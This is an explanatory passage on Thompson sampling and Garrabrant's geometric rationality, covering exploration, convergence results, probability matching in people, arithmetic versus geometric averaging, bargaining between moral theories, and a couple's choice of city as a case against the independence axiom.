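A Thompson sampler has several hypotheses about how actions lead to rewards, each with a probability. Every round has three steps:

1. Draw one hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities.
2. Take the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. Observe the result and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Each action's chance of selection therefore equals the probability that it is the best one.

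Suppose an established treatment cures 60% of patients, while a new treatment's cure rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The new treatment's expected cure rate is only 50%, so a doctor who always gives the treatment with the higher expected rate will never try it. But it has a 40% chance of being better, so a Thompson sampler gives it to the next patient with probability 0.4. If the new treatment is given, the probability for the following patient drops to 0.16 if it fails and rises to 0.64 if it works. As evidence accumulates, the probability approaches 0 or 1, so experimentation declines without a preset schedule.

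Researchers call such problems multi-armed bandits, after slot machines, and call each option an "arm". *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) reports that the method remained obscure until experiments around 2010 showed that it performed remarkably well. It is now used in online advertising, recommendations and website design.

### Three rules for choosing

Garrabrant compared three rules for an agent that cares only about its next reward. Suppose the agent has three hypotheses, which imply different rewards for actions A, B and C:

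| Hypothesis | Probability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Second | 0.3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Expected reward | | 3.8 | 4.7 | 2.8 |

One rule maximizes expected reward and chooses B. Garrabrant calls it AIXI, after Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, although the actual AIXI makes further assumptions. The plurality rule chooses the action most likely to be the best one, which is A. The third rule geometrically maximizes the chance of taking the best action. If the agent takes the three actions with probabilities a, b and c, that geometric expectation is

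a^0.5 · b^0.3 · c^0.2

This product is the same as in the case of beliefs without new evidence, so its maximum is also 0.357, at a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2. The agent chooses each action with the probability it assigns to the hypothesis favouring that action. The plurality rule instead maximizes the arithmetic expectation, which gives no reason to randomize. If the third hypothesis also favoured A, its exponent would be added to the first one's, and the agent would choose A 70% of the time.

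Randomizing lowers the immediate expected reward from 4.7 to 3.87, but the Thompson sampler is less vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. If the reward for C under the third hypothesis were 1,000, the expected reward of C would rise to 200.8 and the first rule would switch to it. The other two rules would not change, because they depend only on which action is best under each hypothesis, not on how much better it is.

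Ortega and Braun (2010) had already derived this way of acting from a similar principle in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*. They imagined a designer who has an expert policy for every possible environment and wants a single agent that behaves as much like the right expert as possible. They minimized the relative entropy of the expert's behaviour with respect to the agent's, averaged over the possible environments. If each expert recommends a single action, the relative entropy for that choice is minus the logarithm of the agent's probability of taking the action, so minimizing the average is the same as maximizing Garrabrant's product.

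Ortega and Braun also showed that the agent must not treat its own actions as evidence. In the table, A is the recommended action only under the first hypothesis. If the agent chose A and conditioned on that choice as if it were an observation, it would become certain of the first hypothesis without having learned anything about the world.

### Imaginary wolves

Garrabrant's main argument for Thompson sampling is about learning. Suppose one action is safe and earns 10, while the alternative earns 9. The agent assigns only 10% probability to this true hypothesis. It assigns the other 90% to a hypothesis that differs only in predicting that wolves will eat anyone who takes the first action, for a reward of 0. The first action then has an expected reward of 1, so an agent that maximizes expected reward avoids it, as does an agent that follows the plurality. As long as either agent avoids the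 first action, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the agent never gets evidence against the false one.

The usual remedy is to take a random action with some small fixed probability. The agent then discovers that there are no wolves, but it goes on acting at random in the same share of rounds forever. Letting the probability fall, for example to 1/t on day t, shrinks that share toward zero but may leave the false belief in place. Suppose the imaginary wolves hunt only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which might be the only days that matter. Even if exploring always means trying the feared action, the chance that the agent never tries it on any of those days is 1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 · …, or about 29%. Cohen, Catt and Hutter make the same point about 1/t exploration in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), and add that an agent whose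 exploration declines more slowly can still miss even rarer events.

A Thompson sampler takes the feared action with probability 0.1 on each of those days, and does not explore when its hypotheses agree on the best action. It will almost surely find out the truth eventually, but after 20 of those days, almost 2,900 years after the start, there is still a 12% chance that it has never tried the action.

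A Thompson sampler that is 90% sure the wolves are real still approaches them one time in ten, however terrible they are, because the rule ignores the size of the loss. This is reckless, although ignoring the size of the stakes also protects the sampler from Pascal's mugging.

Cohen and colleagues proved a general result about this danger for agents that are certain to end up acting optimally in every environment a computer could simulate. If no course of action brings near-maximal rewards forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction, which they call incapacitation. An agent that tried something only a limited number of times would ignore the possibility that one more attempt leads to permanently high rewards, so it has to keep trying everything, including fatal actions. They proved a slightly weaker version for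 agents that become optimal only on average over time, and they count Thompson sampling among the methods affected.

One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but wasn't reckless enough to try. They suggest leaving exploration to a trusted mentor, and think an agent that maximizes expected reward may reasonably stop exploring at some point.

### Claimed and proved convergence

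Garrabrant claims that if the true hypothesis starts with a probability above zero, the agent's chance of taking the action it recommends approaches 1. In the sketched argument, whenever the agent takes a wrong action, the hypotheses that overrated that action tend to lose probability relative to the true one. The argument requires the best action to beat the others by some fixed margin.

Thompson sampling has its strongest guarantees in bandit problems, where they limit regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. Qu and colleagues cite a proof that its expected total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, which is the best possible rate in the worst case. A hundred times as many rounds then bring at most about ten times as much regret, so the average loss per round shrinks.

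Garrabrant's model is broader, because the environment can respond to the whole history of actions. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies this setting for agents that discount later rewards. The agent draws a hypothesis, follows the best plan under it until the remaining rewards hardly count, and then draws again. If the hypotheses form a list that includes the truth, the expected gap between the agent's discounted future reward and the best it could still achieve approaches zero. This comes close to Garrabrant's claim when the agent cares almost only about the next reward and the best action is better than the others by a fixed margin. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

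It also doesn't imply that the mistakes ever stop. In a counterexample from the same paper, an agent can receive a reward of 1/2 per step, or take a two-step detour that gives no reward unless a certain path has opened. The agent has a separate hypothesis for each step at which the path might open. If the path never opens, each failed detour disproves only the hypotheses about steps already past, so the agent goes back to check infinitely often, though less and less frequently.

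Optimality in the theorem is also relative to what the agent can still achieve, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal because all its actions are equally bad. To show that average regret per round approaches zero, Leike and colleagues had to assume that the environment allows recovery from mistakes and that the agent's discounting of the future meets some conditions.

Ortega and Braun warned that convergence does not hold in general. Two hypotheses can agree about every situation that one policy leads to and differ only in situations that another policy takes a long time to reach. An agent that switches policy too soon never reaches those situations, so it gets no evidence about which hypothesis is right. Their proof of convergence covers a finite number of hypotheses and requires evidence to accumulate at a fairly steady rate.

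All these results assume that one of the hypotheses is true. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies what can happen with two arms when all the hypotheses are false. Thompson sampling may settle on the better arm, settle on the worse one, settle on either by chance, or never settle. For example, it never settles if the arms pay out 55% and 50% of the time, but the agent's two hypotheses are that they pay out 80% and 40%, or 40% and 80%. Whenever the agent relies on one arm, that arm pays out less often than the hypothesis favouring it predicts, which shifts probability to the other hypothesis. In the long run, the agent chooses the better arm only about 64% of the time.

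### Why it works, and where it explores too little

Garrabrant's rule maximizes the geometric expectation of the chance of taking the best action, but Thompson sampling does not have the highest chance of taking the best action in any single round. If three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being the best, Thompson sampling picks the best one with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, while the plurality rule picks it with probability 0.5. When one action is 99% likely to be the best, Thompson sampling errs 1.98% of the time, almost twice as often as the plurality rule, which errs 1% of the time.

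Sellke and Valiant (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, showed that the limit of 2 also holds over any number of rounds. On average, Thompson sampling takes a suboptimal action at most twice as often as any other policy, including one that plans its exploration perfectly. This confirmed a conjecture from 2014, and the proof came from an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. The theorem requires that trying one arm reveals nothing about the others. It also counts all mistakes equally, whether the chosen arm is slightly worse than the best or disastrous.

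Qu and colleagues looked at what the method trades off. For two options, they showed that Thompson sampling sets its expected reward in the next round, x, so as to minimize

(M − x)² + v·x

Here M is the expected value for someone who knew which option was better, and v measures the remaining uncertainty about which one it is. In the example of the two treatments, M is 0.68 and v is 0.24. Without the second term, the doctor would give everyone the established treatment, for an expected cure rate of 0.6. With it, the minimum is at 0.56, the expected cure rate when 40% of patients get the new treatment. If the second term had any other weight, then for some priors the agent would commit fully to one option while the other might still be better.

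The same analysis suggests that Thompson sampling often explores too little. A policy that minimizes the sum of squared expected regrets over all future rounds would give the new treatment with probability 0.8, twice as often as Thompson sampling does. And when two options look equally good on average, Thompson sampling does not favour the more uncertain one, although the agent would learn more from trying it without giving up expected reward. In a simulation with two unknown arms, the approximately optimal policy reduced regret by more than 30% over 20 rounds.

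In a linear bandit, each option has several known features and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but shared, so trying one option provides information about others. Earlier guarantees for Thompson sampling in this setting relied on artificially widening the agent's uncertainty, which multiplied the guaranteed regret by roughly the square root of the number of features, or 10 for 100 features. *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* (Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke, 2025) showed that the unmodified method avoids this factor if the available options form a smooth, rounded set such as a ball. Small random changes in the sampled weights then lead to small, varied changes in the chosen option, which together provide enough information. Without that condition, the set may contain an option that gives less reward than the best one and reveals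 nothing, and the method can keep choosing it.

"Feel-good" Thompson sampling gives extra probability to hypotheses that promise high rewards, because the ordinary method can explore too cautiously. Anand and Liaw (2025), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, compared the two methods on eleven benchmarks. The feel-good version generally did better with linear models and logistic models (which predict yes-or-no outcomes), but tended to do worse with neural networks, where the agent can only approximate its probabilities. Favoring high-reward hypotheses helps when those probabilities are accurate but hurts when they are mostly noise.

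### The suitcase lock

A reader of Garrabrant's argument objected that Thompson sampling is too perfectionistic, giving the example of a suitcase with a six-digit lock. In each round, you can guess the combination and earn 10 if you are right or 1 if you are wrong, or you can pass and earn 9. You can also test a combination when you pass, so guessing doesn't teach you any more than passing does. The first guess has an expected reward of 1.000009. But if each combination is a separate hypothesis, the best action under each one is to guess that combination, so a Thompson sampler never passes. It needs about 500,000 guesses on average, and almost every one earns 8 less than passing would.

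Leike and colleagues had published a similar case. One arm always gives a reward slightly below 1. Among n other arms, one gives 1 and the rest give nothing, but it is not known which one gives 1. If the safe arm gives 0.99 and n is 1,000, choosing it 1,000 times earns 10 less than always choosing the best arm, while Thompson sampling earns about 500 less.

As the reader noticed, the geometric average isn't the reason Thompson sampling never passes, because the plurality rule never passes either. Garrabrant agreed, and explained that Thompson sampling contains two maximizations. The first finds the best action under each hypothesis, and the second chooses the probabilities of the actions. Nash bargaining has only the second. We could therefore apply Nash bargaining to the hypotheses directly, by maximizing the geometric expectation of the expected reward under each one. Passing would then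 score 9 and guessing about 1. But this requires a zero point for rewards, which Thompson sampling doesn't need because its first maximization replaces rewards with probabilities.

Direct bargaining can also keep the agent from exploring in the wolves example. If the agent takes the feared action with probability p, its expected reward is 9 + p under the true hypothesis and 9 − 9p under the other. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and rewards counted from 0, the product is (9 + p)^0.1 · (9 − 9p)^0.9. This is highest at p = 0, so the agent never takes the action and never finds out that it is safe. In these two examples, the same step makes Thompson sampling guess at the lock and test the feared action.

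Another solution is to treat the combination as random within a single hypothesis. Passing is then the best action under that hypothesis until someone finds the combination. The rule then depends on how we divide uncertainty between and within hypotheses, whereas expected reward does not.

Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, instead changed what the agent looks for. Suppose there are an enormous number of arms, each with a fixed reward that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Some untried arm is almost certainly better than all the tried ones, so Thompson sampling tries a new arm every round and gets an average reward of 1/2. Their "satisficing" version, named after Herbert Simon's term for settling on something good enough, chooses each arm with the probability that it is the first acceptable one. If a reward of 0.9 is acceptable, this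 version finds such an arm after about ten tries and keeps it. When each round counts for 99.99% as much as the one before, ordinary Thompson sampling has a total discounted regret of 5,000. Satisficing keeps the regret below 100 if the threshold for an acceptable reward is chosen well.

In the lock example, an agent that accepts anything within 1 of the best reward can pass from the start. But it may keep passing after it has learned the combination, and in the wolves example it may settle for the alternative that earns 9. Someone has to decide how much reward is worth giving up, so the size of rewards matters again.

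### Probability matching in people

One of Garrabrant's reasons for the evolutionary conjecture was probability matching, the habit of choosing options in proportion to their chances of success. In a typical experiment, a ball appears on the left of a screen 70% of the time and on the right 30%, independently in each trial, and people earn a reward for predicting the side. Someone who predicts left in 70% of trials and right in the rest is correct 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who always predicts left. Psychologists have studied such tasks since the 1940s, and according to *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, people rarely choose the more likely side every time.

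People match probabilities less consistently than this suggests. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* reports that people matched consistently only when all the options were equally likely, in which case matching is as accurate as any other strategy. When the chances were unequal, they chose the most likely option more often as the experiment went on. Most ended up maximizing when there were three options, but fewer did with two. Paying them for correct answers made little difference.

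Matching may simply be a mistake about chance. *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making* compares it to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails becomes more likely after several heads. The improvement with practice fits this explanation. People may instead doubt that the sequence is random and look for a pattern. Someone who found a real pattern could be right every time, and guesses that imitate the sequence would contain lefts and rights in about the same proportions. Looking for patterns is sensible outside the laboratory, but it cannot work when a computer picks each side independently.

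The third explanation, which *Exploration and recency* favours, is that people keep exploring and give too much weight to recent trials. Recency alone can produce perfect matching. Someone who always predicts the side where the ball last appeared will predict left 70% of the time and be correct 58% of the time.

None of this closely resembles Thompson sampling with a full memory. A Thompson sampler matches the probability that an option is *best*, not how often it wins. After 100 trials with 70 balls on the left, the probability that left is the more likely side exceeds 99.99%, so a Thompson sampler would predict left almost every time. It would also have no need to explore, because the ball shows which prediction was right, whatever the person predicted. Thompson sampling produces matching only if we treat "left this time" and "right this time" as separate hypotheses, which repeats the mistake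 with the lock on a smaller scale.

The evolutionary argument has a similar gap. Splitting choices 70 to 30 would suit a lineage whose members all face the same outcome and die if they chose wrong, like seeds exposed to the same weather. In the experiment, however, one person's rewards add up over repeated choices.

Thompson sampling comes closer to probability matching when the sampler has a short memory. A Thompson sampler that started with no idea of the frequencies and remembered only the last three trials would predict left about 69% of the time. Forgetting old evidence makes sense if the frequencies may change, but if they stay fixed, it lowers the share of correct predictions from nearly 70% to about 57%.

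## The boundary between arithmetic and geometric averaging

Nash bargaining averages arithmetically over the results that one person might face and geometrically over people, while Thompson sampling averages arithmetically within each hypothesis and geometrically between hypotheses. In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, Garrabrant calls the line between the two averages the *AM-GM boundary*, after the initials of the arithmetic and geometric means. The general form is

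G across units of ( E within each unit of the quantity )

A unit can be a person, a hypothesis, a family or one of a person's drives. Within a unit, only the total counts, so one member may lose everything if another gains more, which Garrabrant calls exploitation. Between units, the product prevents any unit from ending up with nothing.

### Large and small units

Suppose we divide $100 among Dora, Emil and Finn. Dora gets three points of utility from each dollar, and Emil and Finn each get one. Each person has a weight of 1/3, and a unit has the combined weight of its members.

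| Units | Dora | Emil | Finn | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | $100 | $0 | $0 | 300 |
| Dora with Emil, Finn alone | $66.67 | $0 | $33.33 | 233 |
| Each person alone | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 | 167 |

In the middle row, Emil's unit gets another third of the money because of his weight, and all of it goes to Dora. Dora's and Emil's utilities must be on a common scale for this row, but Finn's utility can have a separate scale.

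If a single unit includes everything, the rule is ordinary expected utility maximization. Garrabrant illustrates units that are too large with the agent that never tests its belief in imaginary wolves and with the utility monster.

Units can also be too small. Suppose an agent chooses among actions worth 6, 3 and 1. If we treat each of the ten points of utility as a separate party, which benefits only when the agent takes the action that point belongs to, the agent chooses probabilities a, b and c to maximize a^6 · b^3 · c. It therefore takes the actions 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, for an average of 4.6 instead of the 6 it would get by always taking the best one. It would do this forever, even though it knows what each action is worth. Given one action worth 100 and a thousand worth 1 each, it would take the best one only 9% of the time. Garrabrant describes such an agent as effectively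 never maximizing.

### Chances first or results first

The order of the two averages matters too. Suppose we can either flip a fair coin to decide which of two people gets a utility of 1 while the other gets 0, or give both 0.4 for certain. If we first average each person's utility arithmetically over heads and tails, the coin flip gives each of them 0.5. The geometric mean over the two people is then also 0.5, so the coin flip is better than the certain 0.4. If we instead first take the geometric mean over the two people, heads and tails both score √(1 · 0) = 0. The coin flip then scores 0 overall, so the certain 0.4 is better.

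| Option | Each person's chances first | Each result first |
|---|---|---|
| Both get 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A coin decides who gets 1 and who gets 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A coin decides whether both get 1 or both get 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The first person gets 1 and the second gets 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who first averages over each person's chances cares about fair chances. They would rather toss a coin for the prize than hand it to the first person, but they are indifferent between a coin toss that one person wins and the other loses and one that both win or lose together. Someone who first averages within each result cares about fair results. They prefer that both people win or lose together, but if one person must end up with nothing, they see no point in tossing a coin to decide who.

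Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe the same division in welfare economics. *Ex ante* criteria, such as Garrabrant's rule, use people's preferences before they learn what happens, while *ex post* criteria use their preferences afterwards.

Philosophers have debated the two orders in discussing prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The standard objection to the ex post version is that it can recommend an option that lowers everyone's expectations. In the table, it recommends 0.4 for each person when both could have expected 0.5. *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (Gustafsson, 2021) argues that the ex ante version has much the same fault when people make several choices in a row.

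Geometric averaging can fail in this way too. Suppose the two people choose the coin toss but can still switch to 0.4 each after seeing the result. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, one of them is about to get nothing, so the rule requires them to switch. They therefore end up with 0.4 each, which they turned down before the toss. To avoid this, they have to keep to their original plan after seeing the coin.

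Garrabrant averages over coin tosses arithmetically in Nash bargaining and geometrically in Kelly betting. In Nash bargaining, heads and tails are two possible results for one person, so they belong to the same unit. In Kelly betting, the self who sees heads and the self who sees tails are separate units. If we divided both people in the example into such selves, two of the four would get nothing, and the coin toss would score 0 after all. *Ex ante prioritarianism and negative-leaning utilitarianism do not override individual interests* makes a similar point about time. If every moment of a person's life counts as a separate individual, ex ante prioritarianism no longer differs from ex post prioritarianism.

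### Preferences about one's own world

Garrabrant also applied the boundary to the parts of a single person. In this example, two-thirds of you wants to save the world and one-third wants to play video games. If the two parts bargain over your time, you spend two-thirds of it saving the world. The world-saving part then proposes that you work hard if you turn out to be in a position to make a difference, and play games otherwise.

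In the model, there are five types of world, and an hour's work in world i is i times as likely to save it as an hour's work in world 1. Let pᵢ be the share of your time that you would spend working in world i, and let

S = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

measure the world-saving part's success. If the other part is a single subagent that wants as much gaming as possible in total, whichever worlds it happens in, you maximize

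S^(2/3) · (5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅)^(1/3)

The best plan is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), with only games in worlds 1 and 2 and only work in the other three. S is then 12, and the gaming total is 2. We can check this by adding a small amount of work, x, in world i. This raises S by a fraction ix/12 and lowers the gaming total by a fraction x/2. S has twice the exponent, so the gain is ix/6, which is smaller than the loss in worlds 1 and 2, equal to it in world 3, and larger in worlds 4 and 5.

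Garrabrant thinks this plan mistreats the part that likes games. You may care equally about saving every world, but your wish to play is probably a wish to play in the world you are in. If you asked that part in advance, it would choose some gaming in every world over a larger total confined to a few. The model should therefore have five gaming subagents, one per world, each with a weight of 1/15 and a utility of 1 − pᵢ. You then maximize

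S^(10/15) · (1 − p₁)^(1/15) · (1 − p₂)^(1/15) · … · (1 − p₅)^(1/15)

The solution is pᵢ = (i − 1)/i, or (0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5). Garrabrant's proof uses the fact that a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers:

1. Multiply each factor 1 − pᵢ by 10i. Constants like these don't affect which plan is best.
2. The expression is now the geometric mean of 15 numbers. Ten of them are equal to S, and the others are 10(1 − p₁), 20(1 − p₂), 30(1 − p₃), 40(1 − p₄) and 50(1 − p₅).
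3. The last five add up to 150 − 10S, so all 15 add up to 150, whatever the plan. Their arithmetic mean is always 10, and their geometric mean can't be higher than that.
4. The two means are equal only if all 15 numbers are 10. Setting 10i(1 − pᵢ) = 10 gives pᵢ = 1 − 1/i. S is then 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, as required.

We could divide the world-saving part by world too. Each world would then have its own bargain, and you would work 2/3 of the time in each.

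| Which preferences are local | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 | S | Total gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 10 | 1.67 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Only gaming | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 10 | 2.28 |

In the last row, you do no work in world 1, but this doesn't exploit the world-saving part, which prefers that you give priority to other worlds. In world 5, you play only 20% of the time, less than the one-third that a separate bargain would give, because the world-saving part gives up work elsewhere in return for more work there. Garrabrant notes that this plan allows as much trade between worlds as possible. You might have reason to play more, since the parts of you in other worlds aren't present to enforce the deal, but Garrabrant finds it hard to imagine a good argument for playing less.

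Someone who thinks saving the world is vastly more important than games does have such an argument. Compared with the middle row, the last row gives up a sixth of the chance of success for about a quarter of one world's time spent on games. The rule can't reflect how much more important saving the world is, because multiplying the world-saving part's utility by a constant, however large, doesn't change the plan.

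### Bargaining between moral theories

Splitting the gaming subagent changed the plan only because the five pieces wanted different things. Five copies that all wanted the largest total would have left the plan at (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), because five factors of x^(1/15) multiply to x^(1/3). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this insensitivity to duplicates as an advantage of bargaining between moral theories. Duplicates can change the choice of someone who follows the theory they find most credible. With 60% confidence in one theory and 40% in another, they would follow the first, but they would switch to the second if the first were listed as two identical theories with 30% each.

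The result does depend on how we divide up the *choices*. In an example from the same paper, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She also has to give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She is equally confident in total utilitarianism and in common-sense morality, which value the four combinations as follows:

| Jenny's choices | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
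|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over each choice separately, with gains measured from the worse option, Jenny should toss a fair coin both times, which gives each theory an expected value of 0. If they bargain over both choices at once, with gains measured from −10, the product of the gains is 19 · 19 = 361 for the second row and 10 · 10 = 100 for the coin tosses. The second row gives both theories a value of 9, because Jenny follows each theory on the choice where its stakes are higher.

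This makes a strong case for bargaining over everything at once, but nobody can list all the choices they will ever face. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any smaller bundle is arbitrary, yet the bundle affects the answer. Adding up values avoids this problem when the issues are separate, as they are here. Letting two die and reducing extinction risk each win by 18 points, whether Jenny considers the choices together or one at a time.

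A single large bargain doesn't always benefit everyone either. Suppose that after heads, two people get utilities of 1 and 10 whatever they do, while after tails they can divide one point of utility between them. If they wait for the toss, they split the point equally, so their expected utilities are 0.75 and 5.25. If they bargain beforehand, the product of their expected utilities is largest when the first person gets the whole point, which makes those utilities 1 and 5. The second person would rather wait, because bargaining beforehand loses them their share after tails.

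Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, showed that a rule must be utilitarian if it always picks Pareto-optimal outcomes and the timing of the decision makes no difference. If we weaken the timing condition to require only that deciding early never lowers anyone's expectations, and add Nash's condition of contraction independence, the rule must be either utilitarian or egalitarian, which rules out maximizing Nash's product.

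Another objection from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concerns the order of the averages. James has a fixed sum to give away. Under one theory, he can do good only by fighting poverty, and under the other, only by improving animal welfare. Many people in his position want to split the money, and if he is equally confident in both theories, the Nash product supports an even split. But it gives the same score to tossing a coin to decide which cause gets everything, because each cause still gets half the money in expectation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy with the coin.

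If they are right, these people average within each result first, because that order gives the coin a score of 0. One defence of the coin is that if many donors each tossed a coin, the two causes would still get almost equal shares of the total. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this solves a coordination problem among donors, and that we should first settle what a single person ought to do. They tentatively prefer adding up values, although they find bargaining somewhat better at limiting the influence of theories with tiny credence and enormous stakes.

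### Where to draw the line

Garrabrant has no general rule for placing the boundary and thinks it depends on context. Garrabrant would let subagents, relatives or fellow citizens exploit one another in some cases but not in others. Larger units may eventually be right, even if smaller ones are better while we are still exploring and learning.

Two readers of *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* both suggested adding values that are commensurable, meaning we can measure them on one scale, and multiplying those that aren't. They disagreed about how this criterion applies to a person's conflicting views of the world. One found it strange to treat views held by a single person as incommensurable, while the other compared them to islands with no easy path between them.

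The criterion explains why bargainers without a common scale should multiply their utilities, but it doesn't fit Kelly betting. The bettor's possible selves all count their wealth in dollars, yet Garrabrant still gives each of them a protected share. Similarly, parents who could measure exactly how much each child enjoys a dollar might still refuse to spend everything on the child who enjoys it most.

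We can also have reasons not to put things on one scale even when we could. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) argues that people and groups need some things that are not for sale to hold out against pressure. Nobody can trust a leader whose integrity can be bought, and a country that trades away some territory makes its promise to defend the rest less credible. The essay also discusses land value taxes, which economists like because they push land towards its most productive use. Such a tax might force a community hub that earns little to close, and treating all landowners as one unit makes that closure look like progress. The essay links efficiency with arithmetic rationality and autonomy with geometric rationality, but leaves open how to draw a principled boundary between them.

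Another proposal is to add utilities when the winners from a decision could compensate the losers. If the winners actually do so, and can transfer utility at a fixed rate, we don't need to treat the group as a special unit, because maximizing the Nash product already selects the largest total, as it did with Alice and Bob's tokens. If they don't pay compensation, adding lets the winners keep all their gains. The losers may accept that if they care about the winners or expect to win next time, so their consent seems a better reason for adding than the possibility of compensation.

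A third consideration is control. As the gamble with a hundred other Earths showed, someone who cares about a large background that they can't affect maximizes almost arithmetically. In *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant suggests that caring about things one can't control is wasteful, so evolved agents may tend to care about roughly as much of the world as they can control. Considering control helps us decide how much of the world to include in the calculation, but not whom we may sacrifice for whom. For example, parents control the whole family's budget, but that doesn't settle whether the family is one unit or several.

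The gaming model suggests a more direct test. We can ask a part of a person, before it knows which world it is in, whether it would accept less in some worlds for a larger total. We can treat it as one unit if it would, but should treat it as several if it insists on something in every world. However, a single subagent could also prefer an even spread because each extra hour of gaming in the same world is worth less to it than the last. If its utility were the sum of the square roots of the gaming time in each world, the best plan would be about (0, 0.64, 0.84, 0.91, 0.94), which also leaves some time for games in every world. A preference for an even spread is therefore weak evidence that a part of a person is several parts with separate claims.

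## Randomizing for fairness and the independence axiom

When we average geometrically over people, a lottery can score higher than every outcome it might produce. The VNM axioms rule out preferring a lottery to all of its outcomes. Garrabrant accepts this preference and gives up the independence axiom, using a story about a married couple to explain why.

### Alice and Bob choose a city

Alice and Bob are deciding where to buy a house and spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, where he could try to save the world. He would like that much more than living in either city, while Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They think Bob has an 80% chance of getting the job, and they will find out next week. If he gets it, they will move to California, but they need a plan in case he doesn't.

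Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these numbers fit the story:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.15 | 0.35 | 1 |

Alice and Bob have equal weight, so the product of their expected utilities ranks plans in the same order as the geometric mean.

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.15 | 0.150 |
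| Boston | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| Lottery with a 37.5% chance of Atlanta, otherwise Boston | 0.6875 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise Boston | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.435 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.498 |

Without California, Boston beats Atlanta. Moving to Atlanta would double Alice's utility but cut Bob's by 57%. (Adding the utilities would favour Atlanta, but we have no reason to think that Alice's unit equals Bob's.) A lottery does better still. If the chance of Atlanta is x, Alice expects 0.5 + 0.5x and Bob expects 0.35 − 0.2x, so the product is

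0.175 + 0.075x − 0.1x²

which is largest at x = 0.375.

With an 80% chance of California, the couple should plan on Atlanta if Bob doesn't get the job. Garrabrant explains that Bob does so well in the worlds where they live in California that Alice can get her preference in the others. Atlanta is a better fallback than Boston once the chance of California exceeds about 6%, and above about 24% it is also better than any lottery between the two cities.

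### Where independence fails

Under the independence axiom, mixing the same 80% chance of California into both options cannot reverse the couple's preference between them. Neither spouse violates the axiom individually, since Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston with or without the chance of California. That chance of California adds 0.4 to Alice's expected utility and 0.8 to Bob's, whichever city is the fallback.

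The reversal comes from multiplying the two expectations. An amount that both options share cancels out when we compare sums, but it changes the ratios between the options' expectations, which determine which product is larger. When both options are mixed with California, choosing Atlanta over Boston lowers Bob's expected utility by less than 5% and raises Alice's by 20%.

Preferring the lottery also violates independence. The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta. Mixing a 62.5% chance of Boston into both options leaves the first as Boston for certain and turns the second into the couple's favourite lottery, so independence requires them to prefer Boston for certain. An expected utility maximizer may be willing to toss a coin between equally good outcomes, but never has a reason to insist on it, because a lottery's expected utility can't exceed the utility of its best outcome.

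The couple's preference for lotteries can go further than most people would accept. If Bob already had the job, moving to California would score 0.5, but a lottery with a 9% chance of Atlanta instead would score 0.503, so they would draw lots over whether he should turn the job down.

### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Economists had a similar debate decades earlier. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) concluded that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. His argument assumes that society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, just as each person's do. In 1967, Peter Diamond objected that a fair-minded planner would violate those axioms.

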